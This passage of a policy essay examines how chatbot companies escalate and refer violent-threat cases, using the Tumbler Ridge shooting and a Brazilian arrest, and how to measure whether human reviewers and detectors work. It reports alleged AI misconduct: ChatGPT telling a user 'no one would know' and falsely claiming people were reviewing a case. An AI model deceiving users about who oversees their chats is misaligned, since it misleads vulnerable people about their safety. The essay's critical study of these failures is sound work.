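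Colleagues can help too. One workshop participant felt less lonely and more secure when sharing responsibility for the outcome, though a company still needs to name the person who makes each decision. Another group wanted a "Board of Shame" for funny or strange exam answers, which one member thought would be extremely motivating. Posting users' private messages this way would be a serious breach of trust. Reviewers could instead hold regular closed meetings with a clinician to discuss cases without names, which would give them the same companionship and might also improve their judgement.

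## Escalating serious cases and referring them to outside bodies

A reviewer who judges a case correctly may still lack the authority to act on it. If a user seems likely to attack someone, the reviewer has to escalate the case to a colleague who has that authority. That colleague then has to decide whether to refer it to someone outside the company, such as the police. In 2025 OpenAI's staff escalated the case of a user who went on to commit one of the worst mass shootings in Canada's history, but the company did not refer it.

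### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but, from what it could see at the time, did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral.

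The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a disagreement among the staff that O'Leary did not mention. Van Rootselaar had written about gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees discussed her messages. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

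Survivors and victims' families suing OpenAI make more serious claims. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs say that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators and that Sam Altman approved the decision. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

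OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He also denied that public relations played any part, and said the investigators and legal department report to him. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon did not say whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports from court documents that she had used the same device for both accounts. The plaintiffs allege that from June until the attack she asked ChatGPT over 100 questions about explosives and altering her firearms, and that it treated them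 as routine.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, wounded about 25 others and killed herself. A police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026). In April Altman apologised to the town for not contacting the police earlier. DW reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient."

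More of the conversations became public in December 2026, after OpenAI lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The company has asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its users' First Amendment right to receive information and ideas. The plaintiffs' account of the conversations and of who decided what therefore remains an allegation.

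### What the people in the process lacked

After software raised an alert, people read the messages and their managers discussed what to do, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing.

If the Journal's report is right, the most worried employees lacked the authority to call the police themselves. That limit is defensible, because one anxious employee should not be able to send officers to a stranger's home. An arrangement that leaves the company and the plaintiffs still disputing who made the decision eighteen months later is harder to defend. When a dozen people discuss a case, each can also assume that somebody else is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk with just two overseers in their hiring exercise.

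The criteria were a problem even if everyone applied them correctly. The attack came eight months after the June review, so even someone who knew it was coming could have said then that it was not imminent. Imminence is a sensible test for making an emergency call but a poor one for deciding whether the police should know about someone at all, because it leaves no suitable response to a serious threat with no set date.

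OpenAI's reviewers also could not see Van Rootselaar's history with the local police, who had no access to the chats. According to NPR, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who write messages like these goes on to attack someone. Suppose also that a history of police removing guns from the home is 30 times as common among those attackers as among the other people who write such messages. The odds of an attack are then

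odds after = odds before × 30,

so 1 to 999 becomes 30 to 999, or about 3%. A reviewer who sees a risk of 0.1% might reasonably keep quiet, while an officer who sees 3% would want to visit. The company should therefore base its decision partly on what the recipient might know. Local police can also rule people out, for instance because they know that the user has no access to weapons.

A referral might still have failed. The police already knew about the household and had removed the guns only temporarily. Even the plaintiffs claim only that officers may have recognised the need to step in.

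Finally, nobody followed up effectively. Banning a user also closes the account the company was watching, and OpenAI relied on its software to detect whether she came back.

The case looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. OpenAI has not said how many other accounts looked equally alarming that summer but belonged to people who hurt nobody. If there were hundreds, the refusal is easier to understand, though the procedure would still have the same gaps.

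### The revised procedure

OpenAI began changing its referral rules before the attack. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that the company had consulted mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months earlier. The criteria now account for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

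She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the violence detectors' thresholds. OpenAI's April statement mentioned structured criteria, which have reviewers answer the same questions about every case, such as whether the user has named a victim or can get a weapon, instead of relying on an overall impression. OpenAI did not list its questions.

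Dropping the requirement for a stated target and time makes sense, because someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot everything. But those details also help distinguish a plan from a fantasy, so the new rule will probably produce more mistaken referrals as well as more justified ones.

OpenAI's April statement still reserves police notices for an "imminent and credible risk" to other people. The new flexibility concerns what counts as evidence of such a risk. O'Leary's remark about the June account suggests that staff now interpret "imminent" loosely. Interpreting so strict a word loosely can lead different shifts to different decisions on similar cases, and a separate category for serious threats without a date would be clearer. O'Leary's remark is also weak evidence that the new rule works, because it came after everyone knew what the user had done. The company could test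 the rule by having threat-assessment specialists apply it to old cases without telling them the known outcomes.

The company has since also changed what ChatGPT will discuss. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, and will not reconstruct an attack. This change addresses another of the plaintiffs' claims. *Barbie with a body count* (Johnson, 2026) describes an exchange six months before the shooting in which Van Rootselaar asked whether people would idolise her, and ChatGPT allegedly described the attention she would get.

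### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February, so there was roughly one referral for every 4.5 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI volunteered more cases in three months than it received content requests in the previous six. Its own criteria now strongly influence which conversations the police see.

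Rijo points out that OpenAI's announcement did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It would also help to know how many cases reviewers escalated and managers then declined, and how often the police already knew the person. Without these figures, a rise in referrals next quarter could mean that more users are dangerous, that the detector has improved, or that staff are afraid of missing another case like Tumbler Ridge.

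OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports. One is about a man in Brazil whom police arrested on 19 June, before the quarter began, so his case cannot be one of the 200.

The other is a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida case in which a man told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. Police arrested him after a report from OpenAI, and he received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. A sentence is better evidence of a real threat than an arrest, because a court has considered the case. But two successes chosen by the company are weak evidence about its other referrals.

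### The Brazilian farmer

The Brazilian case shows how hard it can be to tell a success from a mistake. Diniz (2026) reported it for BBC News Brasil in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, and InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026) reprints a later BBC version in Ukrainian.

For almost two months, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil sent ChatGPT messages about killing people. He wrote that he had offered someone money to kill him and his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. A cybercrime unit in Brazil's Ministry of Justice passed the information to the state police, who arrested him three days later. They believed he meant to kill the boy by 20 June, the day after the arrest. They found a noose and four bottles of unidentified substances in his house.

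He spent 54 days in custody. When the police released him in August, he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son, but prosecutors had not charged him. He denies that he meant to harm the boy, and his lawyer says he was only talking nonsense to a chatbot. Under Brazilian law, a person generally commits an offence only once they have started to carry it out, so investigators were checking his phone for signs that he had contacted a hitman.

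The referral may have saved a child with a day to spare if the police are right, but if the lawyer is right, a man lost nearly two months of his freedom over words. The search gives some support to the police account, though a noose is stronger evidence that the man was suicidal than that he planned to kill someone else.

The police could not examine the whole conversation, because OpenAI had sent them the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The company did not explain why. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the full exchange was necessary and would show whether the chatbot had steered the conversation. The replies are also needed to interpret the user's messages, since "I would do it on Friday" could be answering a question about a plan or about a character in a story.

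### Missed attacks and mistaken referrals

Patricia Peck, a professor of digital law, told the BBC that a company can have an ethical and sometimes a legal duty to act when there is a specific victim, available means and an immediate risk. The farmer's case meets all three conditions, but Van Rootselaar's first account, as OpenAI described it, probably does not. To catch cases like hers, a company has to report people on weaker evidence, and more of the people it reports will be harmless.

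The cut-off rule for alerts can also be applied to referrals. The harm from failing to refer an attacker is the harm of the attack multiplied by the chance that the police would have prevented it. If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, and the police would prevent one attack in five, the company should refer anyone whose risk of carrying out an attack is above about 1 in 2,000. Among people at that cut-off, the police would make about 10,000 visits for each attack they prevented.

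Few people would want to live under such a policy. The rule supports it because it weighs each referral separately, leaving out what else police could do with the time spent on 10,000 visits and how people would react to the policy. Users who fear a visit may stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts, including some whom a calm reply or a helpline would have helped. The company would never refer these users, so its case files would not show the harm. The detectors would also lose some of the messages they depend on.

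The harm to each person can also be serious. An unexpected visit from armed officers can frighten someone in a mental health crisis and make the situation more dangerous. Neighbours and employers may hear about the visit, and a user who was joking has no easy way to prove it. In a country that jails critics of the government, reporting an angry message about an official could put a harmless user in prison. Fernandes warns that if AI assessments alone become a normal reason to investigate, anyone could be investigated because of how a machine interpreted their words.

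Staying silent also carries risk. The children in Tumbler Ridge had no say in how much risk OpenAI took on their behalf, and a user has a weak claim to privacy for a real plan to kill people. The case for a referral is strongest when trained reviewers have read the full context and believe the threat is real, and weakest when the company is reacting to a score or to the fear of a lawsuit.

Telling users truthfully whether people may read or report their chats would reduce one of the harms with little downside. According to the complaint that Johnson describes, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar that it was not calling the police and that "You could tell me anything and no one would know." In fact, OpenAI's staff can read flagged chats and report them. ChatGPT also falsely told Allan Brooks that people were already reviewing his case. Therapists normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the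 start. A chatbot could explain them when a conversation turns to violence, though some users will then say less.

### Passing the overload on

Referring a case moves it from the company's queue to an outside body's, and that second queue can become large. In the United States, for example, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that passes reports to the police. OpenAI's transparency page lists 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026.

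That is about 700 a day, and around 300 times the rate at which OpenAI refers violent threats. If each report took ten minutes to read, OpenAI's alone would keep 27 people busy for 30 hours a week. NCMEC also receives reports from many other companies. Police forces then have to find the people involved, which takes far longer than ten minutes.

The law largely lets the company decide how much detail to include in a report. A report might contain an illegal image but no indication of whether a person looked at it, where the user lives or what else was in the conversation. An investigator then has to request the missing information before starting, or put the report aside. A company that faces penalties for failing to report, but not for reporting badly, has an incentive to send whatever it has. OpenAI's headline figures cover the number of reports and pieces of content, but not how many reports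 helped identify a child or an offender.

OpenAI seems to recognise the problem. Its *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to state laws, company practices and safeguards so that investigators can act on reports more quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces a new tool for detecting abuse material and support for police investigators. The tool needs to come with that support because a better detector used by more developers will give the same investigators more reports to read.

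Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge exposed the risks of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal duty to report would make it harder for managers to withhold a case to protect the company's image. But if the law punished only missed threats, companies would refer every doubtful case, including users who may only be writing fiction, and a report like the one about Van Rootselaar could go unread in a police backlog. The law would also need to specify what a useful report contains and fund people to read the reports.

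Schools face a smaller version of the same problem, since many use software that monitors what pupils type and alerts staff. Geekflare's *Florida Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT About Killing His Friend* describes a September 2025 case in which a 13-year-old in Volusia County asked ChatGPT how to kill his friend in class. The school's monitoring software, Gaggle, flagged the question, school officials told the officer stationed at the school, and the police arrested the boy. He said it was a joke about a classmate who had been annoying him.

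A school has local knowledge that OpenAI's reviewers lack. Teachers know both boys, and someone can speak to them within minutes. The officials may have been right to call the officer at once, because they could not rule out a weapon. Keeping the boy under supervision while a counsellor talked to him might have settled the question without an arrest.

Staff need time for conversations like that. Suppose a district has 20,000 pupils and the software raises one alert a week for every hundred of them. At twenty minutes each, those 200 alerts would take 67 hours a week, which is more than two counsellors could cover working 30 hours each. If the district buys the software without hiring anyone, the counsellors will have that much less time for the pupils they already see.

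### A workable escalation procedure

The company should first name one person on each shift to decide on referrals, and a deputy to cover absences. That person needs training in threat assessment and should not report to anyone responsible for public relations, government relations or sales. Lawyers can advise on what the law permits, and outside clinicians on what the messages mean, but the record should name one person as responsible for the decision. If OpenAI had such a record for June 2025, releasing it could settle the argument about Lehane.

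Written criteria should separate how serious a threat is from how soon it might happen. The levels below are a starting point that a company would need to test on past cases.

| Level | What reviewers find | Action | Decision within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Apparent intent to harm someone, and signs that it could happen within days | Call the police where the user or the victim is | 1 hour |
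| Serious, no date | Repeated intent or planning, with access to weapons or an earlier ban for violence | Decide whether to refer the case to police threat-assessment staff | 24 hours |
| Worrying | Persistent interest in violence, without signs of intent | Restrict the service if necessary, and review again on a set date | 7 days |
| Harmless | Fiction, history, news or an obvious joke | Close the case and record the reason | 7 days |

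The farmer's messages would belong in the first row. Van Rootselaar's first account might well have belonged in the second. A system whose only test was whether a threat was credible and imminent had no equivalent of that second row. Cases there require a decision but not necessarily a referral, because many of the people in that row will be harmless.

The deadlines must allow for the time other organisations will spend on the case. In Brazil, the information went through the FBI and a ministry before it reached the local police, who made the arrest the day before the killing was supposedly due. Direct contacts, like those OpenAI has promised in Canada, remove some of those steps. If the decision-maker misses a deadline, the system should automatically pass the case to the deputy. It should not close the case or send it to the police.

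Before any meeting, each reviewer should write down a recommendation and the passages that support it. Otherwise the others may go along with the first senior person to speak. The company should keep these notes with the final decision, along with the names of those who disagreed and their reasons. This record protects both the staff who objected and a manager who refused for good reasons.

Any trained reviewer who still believes that a case is dangerous after it was refused referral should be able to send it to a second decision-maker by signing an objection. This person, who might be an outside threat-assessment specialist on call, should have the power to order the referral, within the original deadline if possible. An adviser without that power may achieve little. OpenAI's wellbeing council, for example, objected unanimously to a product, but work on it continued.

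Suppose the first decision-maker wrongly refuses to refer 20% of real threats, and the second would wrongly refuse 20% of those that reach them. If reviewers object to every wrong refusal, the share of real threats that the company fails to refer falls from 20% to 4%. The improvement will be smaller in practice because the two people will make some of the same mistakes. The second decision-maker will also refer some harmless cases that the first had correctly stopped. Requiring a signed objection limits these referrals, and the company should protect reviewers from retaliation for signing one.

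A referral should let an officer who has never used the chatbot understand the case in a few minutes. At a minimum, it should contain

- the user's name, location and contact details, as far as the company knows them, and how certain they are;
- the important messages with their dates and times, including the chatbot's replies and enough of the conversation to make sense of them;
- any possible victim, place, date or weapon;
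- the reasons for concern, and anything that suggests fiction, a joke or a misunderstanding;
- whether a trained person has read the conversation, and what that person concluded;
- what the company has already done, and whether the user knows about it; and
- the number of a colleague who can answer questions at any hour.

The company should not send months of unrelated private messages. It can preserve the rest of the conversation and hand it over if investigators make a valid legal request. Defence lawyers such as Fernandes then have a way to see the full exchange, without every police force getting a copy from the start. When a user seems to be in a mental health crisis, the referral should say so and ask whether a crisis team can go with the officers or instead of them.

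Someone must also remain responsible for the case after the decision. If the company bans a user for violence, a named reviewer should check one month and three months later whether the person has returned. If a second account appears on the same device, the company should send it straight to that reviewer with the earlier file. This means keeping information about banned users for longer, so the company should set a date for deleting it and let users appeal the ban.

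The company should ask every recipient for a short reply within 30 days explaining whether the police could identify the person, whether they already knew of a risk, what they did, if anything, and what was missing from the referral. Some forces will be unable to discuss individual cases, but they may agree to answer for a whole quarter's referrals at once. Reviewers should not treat a case without an arrest as a false alarm, since a visit may have been enough to prevent violence. If a police force never replies, the company should phone to find out whether anyone there is reading its referrals.

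## Measuring whether human oversight works

A company can easily count its alerts, helpline messages and bans. To find out whether its reviewers prevent any harm, it also has to look for the cases they never saw and check what happened to people after it acted.

### How counts can rise while safety falls

The ten reviewers in the earlier example can read 1,800 cases a week. Suppose the company lowers the threshold for review and the team takes cases in order of arrival.

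| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts sent to reviewers | 1,800 | 3,310 |
| Dangerous conversations among them | 730 | 810 |
| Alerts read that week | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dangerous conversations read | 730 | about 440 |

Alerts rise by 84%, and so do helpline messages if the chatbot sends one with each alert. Another 80 people in danger see a helpline number, but reviewers read the conversations of 290 fewer people in danger.

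The yearly total that California's SB 243 will require from chatbot operators also won't show whether crisis messages went to the users who needed them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment from the American non-profit Common Sense Media, compares ChatGPT's replies to teenage accounts before and after OpenAI launched a teen version in August 2026. On prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58% when the topic was substance use but fell from 63% to 3% when it was depression. ChatGPT also gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the institute's psychiatrists judged that none needed one.

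Ban counts can also mislead. If a banned user opens another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and the company bans that one as well, it counts two bans for one dangerous person. Counts of reports to outside bodies have a similar problem, since OpenAI explains in its child-safety figures for early 2025 that it may send several reports about the same user or piece of content.

### Seven better measures

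These measures take more work than a count, and a company can still distort every one of them.

| Measure | Formula | How to improve the figure without helping anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Precision after review | Interventions that independent experts find justified ÷ interventions they check | Act only on the most obvious cases |
| Estimated sensitivity | Dangerous cases found ÷ (cases found + estimated misses) | Define danger narrowly, or look for misses where there are few |
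| Time from signal to action | Time of the intervention − time of the first worrying message, for the median case and the slowest tenth | Start the clock when a reviewer opens the case, or leave out cases still waiting |
| Changed outcomes | Alerts on which the reviewer changed the proposed action ÷ alerts reviewed | Give reviewers a quota of changes |
| Agreement between reviewers | (Observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) | Test them on easy cases, or let them confer |
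| Successful appeals | Decisions reversed ÷ appeals decided | Reject more appeals, or make it hard to file one |
| What happened afterwards | People who got help ÷ people followed up | Follow up only those likely to give good news |

**Time.** An average response time can hide where the delay occurs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on monitoring AI agents inside AI companies, divides the time into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. A chatbot company that measured only the second part could report that it reviews flags within ten minutes, even if its detector took three weeks to flag someone like Allan Brooks.

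A low override rate may mean that the detector is good or that the reviewers are not paying attention. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine is known to make mistakes and a reviewer never overrules it, the reviewer is not catching those mistakes.

Reviewers may be missing most of the software's mistakes even if the rate at which they overrule it matches its error rate. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 bans, of which 50 are mistaken, and reviewers overrule 50. They may have caught every mistake, but if they chose the 50 at random, they would on average have caught only two or three and let about 47 dangerous users keep their accounts. The company therefore needs to measure both the share of mistaken proposals that reviewers overrule and the share of correct proposals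 that they overrule. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns against treating a high correction rate as proof of good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the numbers.

Reviewers' standards can drift as they develop habits, so the company should recalculate reviewer agreement regularly. In the VERA-MH study, Bentley and colleagues did this after every 30 conversations.

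**Appeals.** If a company suspends 10,000 accounts, 100 users appeal and 60 win, then 60% of appeals succeed but only 0.6% of suspensions are reversed. Neither figure shows how many of the 9,900 unchallenged suspensions were wrong. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences, so the company should also test whether users can find the procedure and check that a different person decides the appeal. Experts should review a random sample of the unchallenged suspensions.

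Outcomes matter most and are the hardest to measure. A company could ask users a week later whether anyone got in touch and whether it helped, and ask their trusted contacts the same. Those who came to harm are among the least likely to answer, so the company should also publish how many people it could not reach.

An alert is most likely at a person's worst moment, and people often feel somewhat better after that, so an improvement after a notice doesn't show that the notice caused it. Withholding help from a random half of suicidal users would be wrong, but a company could randomly assign two wordings of a notice and compare how many contacts call within a day. It could also introduce a feature country by country in random order and compare countries that have it with those still waiting.

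### Estimating what the system missed

Suppose reviewers read *n* randomly chosen conversations that raised no alert, and a share *p* of all such conversations is dangerous. The chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 out of 10 million conversations and find no missed cases, as many as 0.1% of all the conversations, or 10,000, could still be missed cases. This is the 95% upper confidence limit given by the statistical "rule of three".

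In the earlier example with two automated stages, the software missed 190 dangerous conversations out of 10 million. A random sample of 3,000 would have about a 94% chance of containing none of them. To bring the upper bound down to 190, reviewers would have to read about 158,000 conversations without finding one, which would take 26,000 hours.

They can learn much more from the same amount of reading by focusing on conversations that nearly raised an alert. The table shows what they might find in such a sample.

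| Group | Conversations | Read | Dangerous | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropped by the second stage | 47,600 | 3,000 | 6 | 95 |
| Just below the detector's threshold | 100,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 67 |
| All other conversations without alerts | about 9.85 million | 1,000 | 0 | unknown, up to about 30,000 |

Each dangerous conversation in the first group represents about 16, and each in the second about 33. Without these weights, eight dangerous conversations among 7,000 would produce an estimate of more than 11,000 misses. The weighted estimate from the first two groups is 162 misses. Since 810 dangerous conversations reached reviewers, the estimated sensitivity is 810 / (810 + 162), or 83%.

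*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends dividing the sample by score in this way. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people decide which cases are violations. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples more heavily within each group from the cases that look most likely to be errors, then corrects for the uneven sampling when calculating the estimate.

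The 83% sensitivity estimate assumes that the remaining 9.85 million conversations, in the last row of the table, include no dangerous ones, and reading 1,000 of them can't establish that. If the number of dangerous conversations among them were near the upper bound, sensitivity would be about 3%. Sampling near the threshold finds cases the detector almost caught, but it can miss users who write in code or in a language the detector handles badly, because their conversations may score close to zero.

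To find those users, the company needs a source that does not depend on the detector's score, such as complaints, news reports or a second detector that works differently. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether people discover each defect in AI-generated research work during review, after review or after release. A chatbot company could likewise record whether it learned of each dangerous case from an alert, a sample, a complaint or the police. If it learns of a growing share of cases from outsiders, the detector is probably getting worse, however many alerts it raises.

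### The Ash audit

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, used a second detector to look for cases that its safety classifier had missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

The study used a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and flagged 800. Ash's classifier had already flagged 456 of these, and psychologists read the other 344.

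| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Checks that had to raise a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found 80 conversations that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, Ash's conversational model had still given crisis resources, such as the 988 line. In one of those 77, a user had invented a code of shapes and colours for suicidal feelings, which the model recognised but the classifier did not.

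Two psychologists read each case and agreed on 97% of them, and a third settled the rest. Chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement, so the chance-corrected agreement was strong, at roughly 0.9. The researchers raised the judge's threshold in December because it had flagged more cases in September than the psychologists could keep up with.

The audit provides less information about the classifier's accuracy, because nobody checked the 456 conversations it had caught. The classifier found 85% of the real cases that the judge flagged if all 456 were real, and 74% if only half were.

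Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three out of 800. But many of the 800 were harmless, and the paper defines the rate as a share of confirmed cases, which would make it three out of 80, or 3.75%. That figure is too high because the 80 exclude the real cases that the classifier caught and answered with a crisis banner. Among the real cases that the judge flagged, the failure rate is between 0.6% and 3.75%.

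The judge could also have missed cases, so psychologists read another 600 conversations chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the software had decided. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, at most 0.5% of all conversations were failures. But only about 1% involved any risk, so Ash could have failed in about half of those without exceeding this bound. Six successes out of six are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

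The audit is good evidence that the conversational model catches much of what the classifier misses, at least among users willing to share their chats. It checked only whether replies included crisis resources, so it doesn't show whether the replies were otherwise good or whether anyone called a helpline. In one of the three failures, Ash talked a user out of self-harm without giving a helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. The audit would count a helpline message as a success even if the user ignored it.

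### Planted test cases

Companies need to test their reviewers as well as their detectors. A company can plant cases with known answers among the real ones and record how many the reviewers judge correctly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a version for software, in which testers plant flaws such as a hidden back door and measure the share that gets past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. According to the paper, no company has yet published such a test of the reviewers who work behind its AI monitors. Anthropic ran a similar experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code, but it tested users instead of the company's own reviewers.

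Testers can send a planted chat to the chatbot from an ordinary-looking account, which tests the whole process, including the detector, or put it straight into the review queue, which tests only the reviewers. A company that does both can tell whether the detector or the reviewers failed.

Some of the planted cases should be harmless, because otherwise a reviewer who escalated everything would get a perfect score. The cases also have to be realistic, so experts might adapt past cases with the users' consent. Each planted case needs a marker, hidden from reviewers, that prevents the system from notifying a relative or the police once the reviewer has decided.

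Catch rates on planted dangerous cases are more useful for judging a team than an individual. If a team catches 45 of 50 planted cases, its true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. A reviewer who normally catches 90% but sees only five planted cases a month would still miss at least one in about four of every ten months. A manager who disciplined reviewers for a single miss would mostly be punishing bad luck, and would encourage them to escalate everything.

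Planted cases can also improve reviewers' work. People tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and Duhaime, 2026) reports a field experiment on people who label data for AI systems. Labellers missed fewer rare cases when the examples they got feedback on were more evenly split between positive and negative, and when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Planted cases could give the same kind of practice to chat reviewers working through low-scoring alerts, of which perhaps 3% are real, if the reviewers learn the answers soon afterwards.

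The company should tell reviewers that it plants test cases, but not which cases they are. Too many planted cases would delay the review of real ones and expose reviewers to more distressing material. The company could also make the test easy by planting only obvious threats, so outside experts should write or choose some of the cases.

### Common Sense Media's test of alerts to parents

Outsiders can also plant test cases. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute opened more than a dozen ChatGPT accounts with teenage ages and linked each to a parent's account. They played four invented teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert even though every conversation included explicit disclosures.

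Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks did trigger alerts.

| | Before the teen launch | After it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testing period (2026) | 13 July to 17 August | 25 August to 28 September |
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within the hour |

The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a long history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a teenager's statements are. If so, the parents of a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time might not be alerted. In the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

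OpenAI disputes the findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's view that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. In Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), OpenAI says that linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to check the parent's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert.

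The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so the test can't separate the two explanations. The institute did not say how many of the new accounts had passed the three-hour mark. If there were six, a system that worked 39% of the time would have a 5% chance of producing no alerts. Two of the four personas also had eating disorders, and OpenAI did not switch on eating-disorder alerts until 10 September, so any earlier tests could not have triggered them. Linking a dozen new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations would settle most of the argument.

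The figure of two alerts from 450 prompts is easy to misread, because all 450 came from one account and a parent does not need 251 separate warnings. A fairer measure would be the share of crises that led to at least one alert in time. Still, OpenAI did not repeat either alert as the disclosures continued, and neither included the time of the conversation, so a parent could have thought the danger had passed.

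The test also can't show which part of the process failed. The detector may have missed the conversations, or a reviewer may have read them and decided not to send an alert, perhaps after recognising them as a test. OpenAI could look up the accounts and publish the answer.

The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that it takes money from companies whose products it evaluates, and ABC News notes that OpenAI is among Common Sense Media's funders. This funding would be more of a reason to go easy on ChatGPT than to treat it harshly. The institute did not calculate how well its raters agreed, which matters for its judgements of ChatGPT's replies but hardly at all for its counts of alerts.

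Until OpenAI publishes its own figures, parents must rely on either an outside test with gaps or the company's assurances. When the teen version launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive and how often the system failed to send one.

### What a public report should contain

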